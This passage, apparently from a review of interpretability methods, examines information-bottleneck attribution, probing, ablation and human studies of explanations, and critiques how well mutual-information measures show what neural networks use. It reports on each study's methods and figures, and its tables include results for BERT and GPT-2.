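Degradation tests can also be unreliable because an image with missing tiles is unlike anything in the training data. *AttributionLab* (2023) avoids some of this uncertainty by using a controlled setting in which the relevant features are known. IBA was relatively the most faithful of three methods at finding features that supported the output, with precision and recall similar to those of Grad-CAM, an older and simpler method. The comparison left out features that count against the output. *AttributionLab* also found that unfamiliar inputs can change the result of a test that adds pixels back to an image, so small differences on such tests are weak evidence.

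### What each layer discards

IBA works from a layer towards the output. *Quantification and Analysis of Layer-wise and Pixel-wise Information Discarding* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) works from a layer back to the input, measuring how much information about each pixel the layer has discarded by the time it computes its activations for one image.

They add Gaussian noise to the pixels, with a separate standard deviation σᵢ for each, and make the noise as large as possible while the layer's activations stay almost the same. The discarded information for pixel i is the entropy of its noise:

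Hᵢ = log σᵢ + ½ log(2πe)

Doubling the noise that a pixel tolerates adds one bit to its discarded information. Suppose a layer's only unit computes 3a + b from two pixels, a and b. Noise in a affects the output three times as much as noise in b, so the method adds three times as much noise to b as to a, and b's discarded information is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits higher.

The same reasoning applies to whole images. Ma and colleagues assume that the layer is roughly linear over such small changes. In that case, the noise a pixel receives is inversely proportional to the layer's sensitivity to that pixel, and the map ranks pixels just as a map of the layer's gradients would. Taking logarithms turns the sensitivities into entropies without changing the ranking.

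The method makes layers easier to compare. Ma and colleagues limit the change in a layer's activations relative to how strongly the layer responds to a small standard amount of noise. When they divided one layer's weights by four and multiplied the next layer's by four, the network's output and their measure stayed the same, but the size of gradient-based explanations changed. Their measure therefore avoids a problem with binned estimates. The measured amount of discarded information still increases with the amount of change the analyst allows, but in the ResNets they tested, deeper networks discarded more at any fixed allowance.

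The method produces one heat map per layer. Early layers respond to local patterns such as edges, and later layers respond to larger ones. On photographs of birds, more of the highest-scored pixels fell inside the box around the bird than with Grad-CAM (0.493 against 0.355 for ResNet-50, and 0.578 against 0.507 for VGG-16). When Ma and colleagues removed the lowest-scored pixels first, accuracy fell more slowly than with four other methods. This is some evidence that the discarded pixels matter little to the output, although the measure, like conductance, contains no term for the output.

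They also distinguish between using a pixel and being able to reconstruct it. If a layer ignores one pixel of a white wall, a decoder can still fill it in from its neighbours. A unit that adds up all the pixels uses every pixel, but nobody can reconstruct any single one from the sum. They therefore train a decoder and report reconstruction uncertainty as a separate measure. This measure depends on the decoder's design, although they found that it did not change much between decoders.

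In *Explaining Representation by Mutual Information*, Gu (2021) tried to separate what a layer encodes from what is needed for the decision. He used a network that assigns a bird photograph to one of five species after seeing one example of each. His method draws three heat maps of the information that an early layer shares with a late one. The first shows all the information the late layer has about each part of the image. The second shows what remains after a learned mask removes as much information as it can without harming the decision. The third shows the difference between the first two, which Gu calls redundant.

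The first map covered nearly the whole bird and some of the branches. The decision-related map had small spots on the beak and on distinctive feathers, and the redundant map mainly covered the tail and back. This is the most intuitive result of any method here, because a person might say from it that the network uses the beak. But Gu checked the maps only by looking at them. He says the tail and back have no effect on telling the species apart, which he could have tested by covering them.

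The estimates are also weak. The first map uses a lower bound on mutual information and the second an upper bound, so their values are not on the same scale. Gu calls the second estimate very inaccurate and the redundant map less than ideal. Choosing different early and late layers would also change what counts as encoded.

### Following information to the output

Davis, Bhatt and colleagues (2019) proposed Neural Information Flow in *On Network Science and Mutual Information for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*. They estimate the mutual information between units in neighbouring layers and draw the network as a diagram in which thicker lines mean more information. To score an input feature for a class, they multiply the values along each path from the feature to the class and add up the results for all paths.

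These products are hard to interpret as information. A path with two links of 2 bits each has a value of 4, and a path with three such links has a value of 8. If the units form a simple chain, the data processing inequality implies that at most 2 bits can pass through either path.

To explain single images, Davis and colleagues use pointwise mutual information, which is the logarithm inside the average, evaluated for one input and one activation:

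log₂ [ p(x,l) / (p(x) p(l)) ]

An image's score can be negative when a pair of values occurs together less often than it would by chance. For continuous activations, the score comes from a nearest-neighbour estimator, so it also depends on which other images are in the dataset.

Davis and colleagues' main numerical test appears to show the opposite of what they conclude. They compared attributions with raw mutual information between inputs and outputs, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. This is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Neural Information Flow scored 1.0 (p = 0.011), while the existing methods SHAP and Integrated Gradients scored 0.75 and 0.25. A score of 1.0 is the worst possible match, but Davis and colleagues treat it as the best. The test also compares only the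 distribution of scores, so it cannot detect whether the right scores are on the wrong pixels. The rest of their evidence is a heat map for one handwritten digit and a report that two small networks lost little accuracy when links with low values were removed.

Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Deeper Interpretability of Deep Networks*, had much better control over their data. They trained a ten-layer ResNet to recognise 2,000 computer-generated faces, whose three-dimensional shape and surface texture they could vary separately. They then chose two faces and, at each of five viewing angles, made 10,000 noisy versions of each face's shape and 10,000 of its texture.

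For every point on a face, they estimated how much information its variation gave about the output unit for that identity. They made the same calculation for the layer just before the output. To find the features that appear in both, they used a measure of redundancy:

Red(S;L;R) = I(S;L) + I(S;R) − I(S;(L,R))

S is the variation at one point of the face, L is the layer's response and R is the output. If L were the whole layer, it would determine R, so the last term would equal I(S;L) and the formula would reduce to I(S;R), which doesn't depend on the layer. Xu and colleagues avoided this by taking L to be one principal component at a time, which is a direction in which the layer's activations vary a lot. They analysed the first six components, which accounted for only 26–30% of the variance.

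The results appear as faces with coloured regions. For one identity, the important shape features were around the jaw, mouth and forehead, and for the other they were around the cheeks. Only some of the many features the layer represented were also related to the output. Each result is an average over variations of a single face, so it shows what matters for recognising that person. This is more specific than a dataset average but less specific than an explanation of one photograph.

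Xu and colleagues also tested the network's behavior and found that it correctly identified every face with altered shape, while changes in texture reduced its performance by about 55%. Even with five times as much shape noise, it assigned grotesquely distorted faces their original identity in 97% and 94% of cases, although people rely on shape much more.

It also limits what the coloured faces can explain. If the network gave the same answer for all 10,000 shapes, shape carried zero bits of information about the answer. The maps still mark shape features as important because Xu and colleagues measured information about the output unit's score, before the network picks the highest one. The jaw line changed that score slightly but did not change the decision. Reading the maps as reasons for the decision would therefore be misleading, and it took the behavioural test to reveal this.

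### Versions since 2020

Much of the later work on IBA deals with the choice of layer. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) explains that the Gaussian assumption overestimates information more in earlier layers, but a map from a deep layer is coarse, and stretching it to the size of the image adds another approximation. Its method, InputIBA, first fits a mask at a deep layer and then looks for a mask on the input that has the same effect at that layer.

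The best layer varies. *Pixel-Level Explanation of Multiple Instance Learning Models in Biomedical Single Cell Images* (2023) reports that earlier layers seemed to work better than the deepest layer, which was usually recommended. *Extending Information Bottleneck Attribution to Video Sequences* (2025) shows maps from one network with the bottleneck in five places. *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* (2020) applies the method to text and scores each token.

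Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue in *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers* that any single layer misses evidence that the network processes elsewhere. Their method restricts several layers at once with a shared mask, and they report more faithful maps. They also extend the guarantee, claiming that the discarded activations are unnecessary in every targeted layer. The analyst no longer chooses a single layer but still has to choose a range. Hong and colleagues searched for the best range and settled on layers 4 to 12 for their smaller model and 8 to 24 for the larger one.

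*Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability* (2025) attributes unstable results to β, so it removes β and adds up what the network loses as the bottleneck gradually closes. For images, however, it replaces the mutual information with the cosine similarity between the image's vector and the text's, so the map's values are no longer in bits.

A more radical option is to train the network with the restriction in place. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) does this for vision transformers, so the analyst studies the network under the same restriction it was trained with. This avoids the problem that a network may use more information without added noise, but it can't explain a network already trained without a bottleneck. *Spatial Information Bottleneck for Interpretable Visual Recognition* (2025) also changes training,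 then applies existing attribution methods to the trained network.

### The picture and the bits

IBA offers two things, a picture that ranks regions and a scale in bits. Schulz and colleagues present the scale as a major advantage, because it allows comparisons between images and models. Their own results suggest that the tests rewarded only the picture. In this table for ResNet-50, k is the number of activations in the layer, and the degradation score is for 8×8 tiles:

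| β | Average information per activation | Accuracy with the mask | Degradation score | Box score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/k | 0.248 | 100% | 0.573 | 0.606 |
| 10/k | 0.098 | 98.4% | 0.572 | 0.620 |
| 100/k | 0.019 | 42.7% | 0.534 | 0.574 |

Between the first two rows, the information falls by 60% while the degradation score hardly changes. In the last row, the mask destroys so much that the network gets most images wrong, yet the map scores nearly as well as Grad-CAM's (0.536). The tests can't detect an error in the scale. Multiplying every value by ten would change none of the results, because the degradation and box tests use only the order of the scores and the third test uses a correlation.

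The size of the numbers is also a reason for doubt. The layer has 28 × 28 positions and 512 channels, so even 0.098 bits per activation adds up to tens of thousands of bits, while naming one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes takes at most 10. The total clearly doesn't measure how much information the decision contains, although a middle layer may well have to pass far more than 10 bits to the later layers.

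In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) compared nine methods for ranking pixels by importance, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and up to four networks. They added pixels to a blurred image in order of importance, deleted them from the original in the same order, and subtracted the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve. IBA scored 0.455, ahead of RISE (0.422), which masks the image at random, and Grad-CAM++ (0.390). Their own method, Ra-NEM, scored highest at 0.494, though the IBA average leaves out the one transformer they tested.

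Ra-NEM has an obvious advantage because it trains a network to rank pixels in a way that maximises this kind of score. Ra-NEM's values have no meaning beyond their order, yet it can win the test that IBA's supporters would use to show that IBA is faithful. Møller and colleagues suspect that smoothing makes IBA's maps spread beyond the object, which is a visual flaw that has little to do with how well IBA estimates bits.

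If people do need a scale, units of the network's output may suit them better. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, start with noise in place of the image and gradually make each pixel more certain. Like IBA, their method controls how much information the network receives, but its scores add up to the resulting change in the network's average output. A negative score marks evidence against the class. IBA's bits can't be negative, and its mask tends to remove such evidence. The output scale still depends on the starting noise and on how much noise remains at the end.

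The bits may still help to produce a better map, since they are the penalty that determines which activations IBA blocks. Other methods penalise the size of the mask, including one by Dabkowski and Gal that *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) places in the same family as IBA. Researchers could test whether the information penalty helps by running IBA once with each penalty, keeping the layer, noise and smoothing the same, and comparing the maps. They could test the scale itself by taking regions with equal bits from different images, replacing each region with noise, and measuring how much the output changes. If the changes differ widely, telling a person that a region has 3 bits is little more informative than colouring it red.

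## Interventions: does the network use the information?

Researchers test whether a network uses the information in a layer by changing the layer's activations and checking whether the output changes. Two small networks show why this test is necessary.

Suppose a layer has two units that hold independent fair bits, a and b, and the network outputs a. The layer has 1 bit of information about b, but flipping b never changes the output, because no later layer uses it.

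Now suppose both units copy a, and the output is their logical OR, which is 1 if at least one of them is 1. The output always equals a, so each unit has 1 bit of information about the output. But setting either unit to zero doesn't change the output, because the other unit still supplies a. Setting both to zero makes the output 0 for every input, which is wrong half the time.

The result also depends on the choice of intervention. Setting one of the copies to 1 instead of 0 makes the output always 1, which changes it for half of the inputs. An analyst who only tried 0 would have missed that the network responds to each copy.

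A unit can also have a large effect on the output but, by itself, no information about the label. *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (Amjad, Liu and Geiger, 2018) gives the example of a label that is the exclusive-or of two independent units. Each unit alone has 0 bits of information about the label, but if the network outputs the exclusive-or, flipping either unit always changes the output.

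### Removing a property

Probes often find properties that a network had no reason to learn. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In one training set, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the answer. For comparison, they trained the same networks on an equally large sample with mixed tenses. They then trained probes to detect tense in the networks' sentence vectors, and repeated the experiment for the grammatical number (singular or plural) of the subject and the object. For one of the four networks, the probes' accuracy was:

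| Property | Property varied in training | Property constant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Guessing would give 50%. The other three networks gave similar results. Much of the information came from the networks' starting word vectors, which came from earlier training on other text. With random starting vectors, the probes' accuracy for tense in this network was only about 63%, but again it hardly mattered whether tense had varied in training.

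Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task in which a network had to detect whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings. A probe identified which strings contained a c far better than chance, although the c was irrelevant to the task. Networks with fewer units retained less of this information and did the task equally well.

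These experiments show that a probe can detect a property even if the task doesn't need it, but not quite that the networks don't use the property. A network trained only on past-tense sentences might still respond differently to one in the present tense.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses a property, such as part of speech, by removing it from BERT's vectors and measuring how well BERT then predicted words. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property, then projected the vectors to remove the directions the classifier relied on. They repeated this with new classifiers until none did more than one point better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

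In their first experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict, and its accuracy without any removal was about 94%:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
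| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could detect where phrases start and end, but removing this information did no harm. The rank correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removal was close to zero (p = 0.871). With only six properties, that correlation is weak evidence by itself, but the two phrase properties are enough to show that a probe can find information the rest of the network doesn't need.

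There is good evidence that BERT uses part of speech, because removing that information did far more damage than removing random directions. When Elazar and colleagues gave the coarse labels back and retrained the word-prediction step, accuracy rose to 97.3%, so the loss of those labels could account for the damage. The errors are also consistent with BERT using part of speech. When BERT had to guess hidden words, a harder version of the task, removing coarse part of speech cut its accuracy on conjunctions from 78.0% to 4.3% (in one case it replaced "and" with "rotate"), but on nouns only from 42.9% to 34.3%.

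The evidence for grammatical relations is much weaker. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 leaves very little information of any kind. In the hidden-word version, accuracy was 4.67% after removing either the property or random directions.

They also removed coarse part-of-speech information from one layer at a time. When BERT could see the words, removing it from layer 11 did the most damage, although probes could extract it from every layer with over 80% accuracy. When the words were hidden, removing it did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could read it accurately only in the last few layers. Someone who used probe accuracy to find the layers where part of speech matters would have missed layer 3.

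### From units to whole layers

Amjad and colleagues compared mutual information itself with the damage from ablation. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, with 35 to 50 random starts for each set-up. They reduced each unit's activation to one bit, roughly whether the unit was on or off, and calculated how much information that bit gave about the class. Because each unit has only two values and there are thousands of images, this estimate avoids most of the problems that affect estimates for whole layers. They then ranked the units by information and set them to zero one at a time, starting with either the most or the least informative.

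When all the units of an MNIST network were ranked together by how informative they were, removing the least informative ones first did more damage than removing units at random. The difference was small in networks trained with weight decay and large in networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches units off during training.

Within a single layer, the result was the opposite. In networks with ReLU units, removing the least informative units generally did less damage than random removal, and removing the most informative ones did more.

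This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses when the groups are combined. Suppose removing units with 0.1 and 0.2 bits from the first layer lowers accuracy by 3 and 4 points, while removing units with 0.5 and 0.6 bits from the second layer lowers it by 0 and 1 points. Within each layer, the more informative unit matters more, but the second layer's units are more informative than the first's and matter less. Single units in later layers tend to be more informative about the class, but also more redundant. The fourth hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 network has 500 units. The 100 most informative ones were enough for full accuracy, yet Amjad and colleagues had to remove about 250 to stop the network from classifying.

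They conclude that comparing these values across layers is ill-advised, yet most charts of layer information make that comparison. Even within layers, the relationship was weak in networks with sigmoid units and in networks trained with batch normalization, which rescales activations during training. A unit's information therefore seems a useful guide to its importance only in some types of network, and only relative to other units in the same layer.

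For whole layers, the best recent evidence concerns cosine similarity rather than mutual information. Engineers who want to shrink a language model often look for layers that barely change the vectors passing through them, assuming these are safe to remove. They score each layer as 1 minus the cosine similarity between its input and output vectors, so the score is 0 when both point in the same direction. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) compared this score with the accuracy lost on ten datasets when they removed each of 28 middle layers from three models.

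If the score predicted the loss perfectly, its correlation with the change in accuracy would be −1. It was −0.46 for Pythia, −0.23 for Mistral and −0.15 for OLMo. The score put a layer in exactly the right place in the ranking only 6.2% of the time, compared with about 3.6% for a random order of 28 layers. Layer 16 of OLMo looked unimportant by this score, but removing it reduced the model's accuracy by an average of 66%.

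Hinostroza and colleagues also prove that a layer can have an arbitrarily low score and still be essential. Suppose a layer's input vector is (100, 0), and the layer adds 1 to the second number if the answer is "yes" and subtracts 1 if it is "no". The cosine similarity between the layer's input and output is 0.99995, so the score is almost zero. If a later layer multiplies the second number by 1,000 and decides by its sign, removing the small change leaves the network with no basis for its answer.

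The study tested cosine similarity, not mutual information, so its correlations do not apply to layer information. The reason cosine similarity failed is probably relevant to mutual information too, because both measures describe the vectors around a layer but not what later layers do with them. For example, the network needed the relabelling layer described earlier, even though that layer left the amount of information unchanged. Repeating the experiment with estimates of mutual information would show how much this matters in practice.

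The damage also depended on the task. Removing layer 14 of OLMo reduced its accuracy by about 41% on a mathematics dataset and about 1% on a programming dataset. A single importance score for each layer would hide this difference, even if it came from ablation.

### Information under imposed activations

Another approach still uses mutual information but measures it during an intervention. In *Examining the Causal Structures of Deep Neural Networks Using Information Theory*, Marrow, Michaud and Hoel (2020) set each unit of a layer to an independent random value drawn uniformly from its range. They then measure the mutual information between those values and the next layer's activations, which they call effective information. Because they impose the values at random, any information about them in the next layer must have come through the connections.

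They also measure each connection separately, by varying one unit at random while holding the others at zero. The sum over all connections is the layer's sensitivity. Sensitivity minus effective information is its degeneracy, which is the information lost because connections overlap. For the two networks at the start of this section, the values in bits are:

| Network | Sensitivity | Effective information | Degeneracy |
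|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs a and ignores b | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Outputs the OR of two units | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.81 | 1.19 |

The measure correctly gives the ignored unit a sensitivity of zero. It also shows that either of the two copies can drive the output, which setting one of them to zero did not show. But in the OR network, half of the imposed patterns have one unit on and the other off, which never happens with real inputs because both units copy a. Effective information therefore describes what the connections could transmit, which may differ from what they transmit when the network makes its decisions.

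Marrow and colleagues tracked effective information in very small networks, one that classified irises by their measurements and one that classified five of the MNIST digits, shrunk to 5 × 5 pixels. Effective information changed most when the training error was falling fastest, and it stayed roughly flat during overfitting. When they added redundant hidden layers, those layers' sensitivity and degeneracy barely changed during training. They did not test whether effective information predicts the damage from removing a layer.

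The method also has the estimation problems described earlier, because it sorts activations into bins. The experiments used 10 million random samples, which seemed to be enough for layers of up to six units. But the digit network has 25 input units. Even with only two bins per unit, they have about 34 million possible patterns, so the estimate for the network's first step is doubtful.

### How ablation can mislead

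Ablation can put a network in a state it would never reach by itself, which can change the network's answers even when no information is lost. Suppose one unit always outputs 5, another outputs 1 or −1, and the network answers "yes" if their sum exceeds 5. The constant unit carries no information, but setting it to zero makes every answer "no".

Replacing the unit's activation with its average, 5, avoids the problem. But an average can also be a value the unit never takes, since a unit that is always 1 or −1 may have an average of 0. Some researchers instead copy the unit's activation from another input, so that the value is one it really takes. Amjad and colleagues set units to zero, but found in a few cases that the network was slightly more robust when they used the average. Removing random directions, as in amnesic probing, is another safeguard because it shows how much damage any removal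 of that size would do.

Researchers can also retrain the network briefly after the removal, so that its remaining parts adjust to each other. Hinostroza and colleagues found that when they removed a quarter of a model's layers and retrained it, choosing which layers to remove at random worked nearly as well as choosing them carefully. Much of the initial damage may therefore have come from a mismatch between the remaining layers. But retraining may also have taught those layers to do the work of the removed ones, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

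Redundancy causes the opposite error, in which an important part looks useless. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found a real case in GPT-2, a small language model. The task was to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a book to" with the right name. They identified three connections that were enough for 86.7% accuracy with everything else switched off. Removing connections from the full model had these effects:

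| Connections removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

An analyst who removed one connection at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered. One remedy is to remove parts together, as Amjad and colleagues did, but nobody can test every combination. A layer of 100 units has 4,950 pairs and about 10³⁰ possible subsets, and removing units in ranked order tests only one sequence of these subsets.

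Later layers can also repair the damage. Chen and colleagues describe earlier work on GPT-2 that found backup components, which stay largely inactive until someone removes the main ones. Elazar and colleagues saw a related effect in BERT. After they removed information about coarse part of speech from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual.

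One reason is that their method removes only what a linear classifier can find. The next layer may still be able to compute the rest, as in the earlier exclusive-or example. For the same reason, they are wrong to say that a network can't use a property if a probe does no better than chance. That follows only if the probe is at least as powerful as the rest of the network. Probing the later layers after a removal, as they did, at least shows whether the information has come back.

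These problems make a positive result more informative than a negative one. If removing a property hurts performance much more than a suitable control does, the network probably uses that property or something closely correlated with it. If performance doesn't change, the network may not use the information, or it may have a second copy.

### Several explanations can pass the same test

Some researchers use interventions to support the more ambitious claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm. They choose a step of the algorithm and the activations that supposedly represent it. They then run the network on two inputs, copy those activations from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as it would if the network were carrying out the algorithm.

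In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation can pass such tests. They used networks small enough to check every candidate, including one with two hidden layers of three units that computes the exclusive-or of a and b. There are several ways to compute this, such as checking that a or b is 1 but not both, or checking whether either "a but not b" or "b but not a" is true. They tested two candidate algorithms on the same network, and both passed perfectly, each in several places. Many different parts of the network could also reproduce its behaviour by themselves.

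Chen and colleagues report something similar in GPT-2. For the task with names, they found two sets of connections, one of 1,158 and one of 1,289, that share only 96. Each set gave 100% accuracy with everything else switched off. In 20 repeated searches, 7,382 connections appeared in at least one set, but only 11 appeared in every set.

They conclude that GPT-2 has several mechanisms for the task, all active in normal operation. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Their search adjusts an on/off switch for each of about 32,500 connections until the remaining ones perform the task, so, like a fitted attribution mask, it may find a route that the intact network hardly uses. When they removed A and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46.2% even though 1,193 of B's connections were still in place, so B is not an independent backup for A. The results do show that we can't identify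 one set of connections as the explanation just because it is sufficient for the task.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under assumptions it describes as reasonable, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the function that translates activations into the algorithm's steps can be arbitrarily complex. Most researchers use linear translations, which avoids this result but assumes that networks represent information linearly. Choosing how complex to make the translation is similar to choosing how powerful to make a probe.

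Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation has to be unique. If the purpose is to predict or control a network's behaviour, several explanations may work equally well. If the purpose is to understand how the network reached its answer, explanations that describe incompatible algorithms are a problem. The claim that a network uses certain information is easier to defend because it doesn't require choosing between those algorithms. BERT's errors on conjunctions are good evidence that it uses part-of-speech information, regardless of which algorithm it applies to that information.

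## Experiments with people

Interventions can show that a network uses the information in a layer, but someone told how many bits the layer contains may still learn nothing about the network's decisions. A general search of the literature found no experiment that showed people such values and tested what they understood. The search did not check human-computer interaction and visualisation conferences and journals individually, so one may exist there. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) collected 32 papers that measured how well people understood a model with the help of explanations. Many of these papers tested explanations that showed similar examples, the model's confidence or scores for input features.

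Chen and colleagues found that the papers measured three abilities: working out the correct answer, predicting the model's answer, and noticing when the model is wrong. A person can have one without the others. For example, anyone who reads English can tell that "a dreadful film" is a negative review without knowing anything about the network that classifies it. If an explanation claims to show how a network decides, the most relevant test is whether people can predict the network's answers.

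### Using mutual information to choose words and pixels

Some experiments with people tested explanations that use mutual information to decide which parts of an input to show. *Learning to Explain* (2018) introduced one such method, L2X. For each input, it looks for a small set of features, such as ten words of a review, that maximises

I(X_S;Y)

where X_S is the selected part of the input and Y is the model's output. L2X trains two networks together. The first picks the words, and the second sees only those words and tries to predict the model's output. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that this maximises mutual information only if the model and the second network both give the true probabilities. A weaker second network gives only a lower bound, as with the neural estimators described earlier.

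*An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation* (2022) tested L2X against its own method, AIM, and against LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour around one input. Thirty university students guessed whether each of 50 film reviews was positive or negative from ten words, and could also answer that they couldn't decide. The last column below is a calculation from the other two:

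| Method | Accuracy | Undecided | Correct out of all reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 90.10% | 8.41% | About 83% |
| L2X | 83.03% | 12.22% | About 73% |
| LIME | 84.13% | 19.22% | About 68% |

The published accuracy seems to exclude undecided answers, because LIME's accuracy and its share of undecided answers add up to more than 100%. When students made a choice, they were correct slightly less often with L2X than with LIME, but when undecided answers are counted too, they were correct more often with L2X.

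This test provides little evidence about whether the students understood the network. It included only reviews that the network had classified correctly, and it compared the students' guesses with the true label, so a student could score well just by knowing that "dreadful" is negative. No comparison group saw ten random words, so we can't tell how much the selection helped.

VIBI, a method by Bang and colleagues, penalizes long explanations, which *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) describes as a trade-off between sufficiency and brevity. *Adversarial Infidelity Learning for Model Interpretation* (2020) included VIBI in a human evaluation with 500 images of handwritten 3s and 8s, in which only the selected pixels were visible. The human scores appear to be 92.17% for VIBI, 94.37% for a simple gradient map and 70.29% for LIME. The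 gradient map does not use mutual information, so these scores are no evidence that mutual information picks out pixels that people find easier to read.

Neither result transfers to mutual information between layers. L2X and VIBI use only the network's inputs and outputs, so they measure nothing about its hidden layers. The participants also saw words and pixels, which they already knew how to read, rather than values in bits.

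Information bottleneck attribution starts from a layer. *Extending Information Bottleneck Attribution to Video Sequences* compared its heat maps for a deepfake detector with the regions that human annotators considered important, and found moderate agreement. This comparison tests whether the maps look plausible to people, but it doesn't test whether people learn anything from them. The paper suggests that the detector may pick up artefacts that people miss. If so, a faithful map should sometimes disagree with the annotators.

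### Varying how much detail people see

Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023) seem to have come closest to relating bits to human understanding, with an experiment in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*. They explained reward functions, which assign a value to each situation an artificial agent might be in. In one task, the agent had to cross a 5 × 5 grid whose cells each had a reward between −1 and 1. The explanation was a heat map that grouped the cells into one to eight regions.

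They measured two properties of each map. Complexity is I(X;Z), where X is the cell and Z is its region. If all 25 cells are equally likely, a map with five vertical strips has a complexity of log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. Distortion is the mean squared error of the best possible guess of a cell's reward given its region.

A map with five regions of equal size has a complexity of 2.32 bits, whether the regions group cells with similar rewards or follow the columns. But the map that groups similar rewards predicts them much better. Sanneman and colleagues included maps with irrelevant groupings, such as strips, to vary complexity and distortion separately.

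They ran the experiment with the grid and again with a task in which rewards depended on colour. Fifty-one people completed the first version and 47 the second, and the analysis used 45 from each. Each person saw two maps, one for each of two reward functions. After each map, they ranked features by importance, chose a path that should collect as much reward as possible, and rated their mental workload on a standard questionnaire. The rank correlations were:

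| Reward function | Distortion and ranking score | Distortion and path score | Complexity and workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, random rewards | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Grid, smoothly varying rewards | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (p = 0.13) |
| Colours, smoothly varying rewards | −0.47 | Not significant | 0.24 (p = 0.06) |
| Colours, rewards with jumps | −0.40 | Not significant | 0.18 (p = 0.11) |

People understood the rewards better when the maps had less distortion, although in the colour task this showed only in their rankings. Sanneman and colleagues suggest that the effect did not appear in the paths because some people found the best path by guessing, and everyone had to translate a map of colours into a route on a separate grid. When they combined each task's two reward functions and allowed for differences between people, workload increased significantly with complexity in both tasks.

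The effect of distortion isn't very surprising, because the map directly shows people the approximate rewards they have to use. The effect on workload is more interesting, since it suggests that designers could use mutual information to limit the amount of detail in an explanation.

These results don't directly apply to layers, although a layer's information about its input is defined in the same way as complexity here. Sanneman and colleagues related complexity to workload and distortion to understanding. They did not claim that complexity alone predicts understanding, and their strips illustrate why it wouldn't. Participants also saw the maps, not the number of bits. The bits described an explanation that the researchers had made from a known reward function, with no neural network involved. A layer with 2.32 bits of information about its input could have hundreds of units, and seeing that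 number is very different from seeing a map with five regions.

### Can people predict a model after seeing explanations?

Explanations that use familiar words and features often fail to help people predict what a model will do. Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods on text and tabular data. In their forward simulation test, people studied 16 examples with explanations, and none of the methods clearly helped with text. Participants said they found it hard to remember what they had learned from the examples when making predictions.

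*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021), which summarises these results, also describes an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others with models that estimated house prices. People could simulate a linear model with two features but not one with eight. A linear model is a weighted sum, so even a complete and simple description can be too much for a person to use.

Arora and colleagues tried to test explanations under more favorable conditions. Their 173 participants worked with models that classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People guess correctly about 60% of the time on this task, so participants had few useful preconceptions about the answers. The two models, a linear one and a version of BERT, were 87.8% and 89.8% accurate.

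For each review, participants first guessed the model's answer. They then saw the answer and edited the review to make the model less confident, without changing the experience it described. During training, they could watch the model's output and the explanation change as they typed. Each person had 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews, with one test review after every two training reviews to reduce the effect of forgetting. The test reviews had no explanations. People made 7.5 edits per review on average, so each person saw the model's output for about 225 versions of the reviews.

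The results for each group of about 25 people were:

| Model | Explanation in training | Correct guesses | Fall in confidence on test reviews | Test answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | None | 53.1% | 5.9 points | 15.0% |
| Linear | Its weights | 54.5% | 8.9 points | 16.0% |
| BERT | None | 57.1% | 9.2 points | 12.4% |
| BERT | LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 points | 7.7% |
| BERT | Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 points | 13.6% |
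| BERT | Weights of a linear imitation | 60.5% | 14.9 points | 21.3% |
| BERT | The same, plus lists of cue words | 55.7% | 23.6 points | 31.6% |

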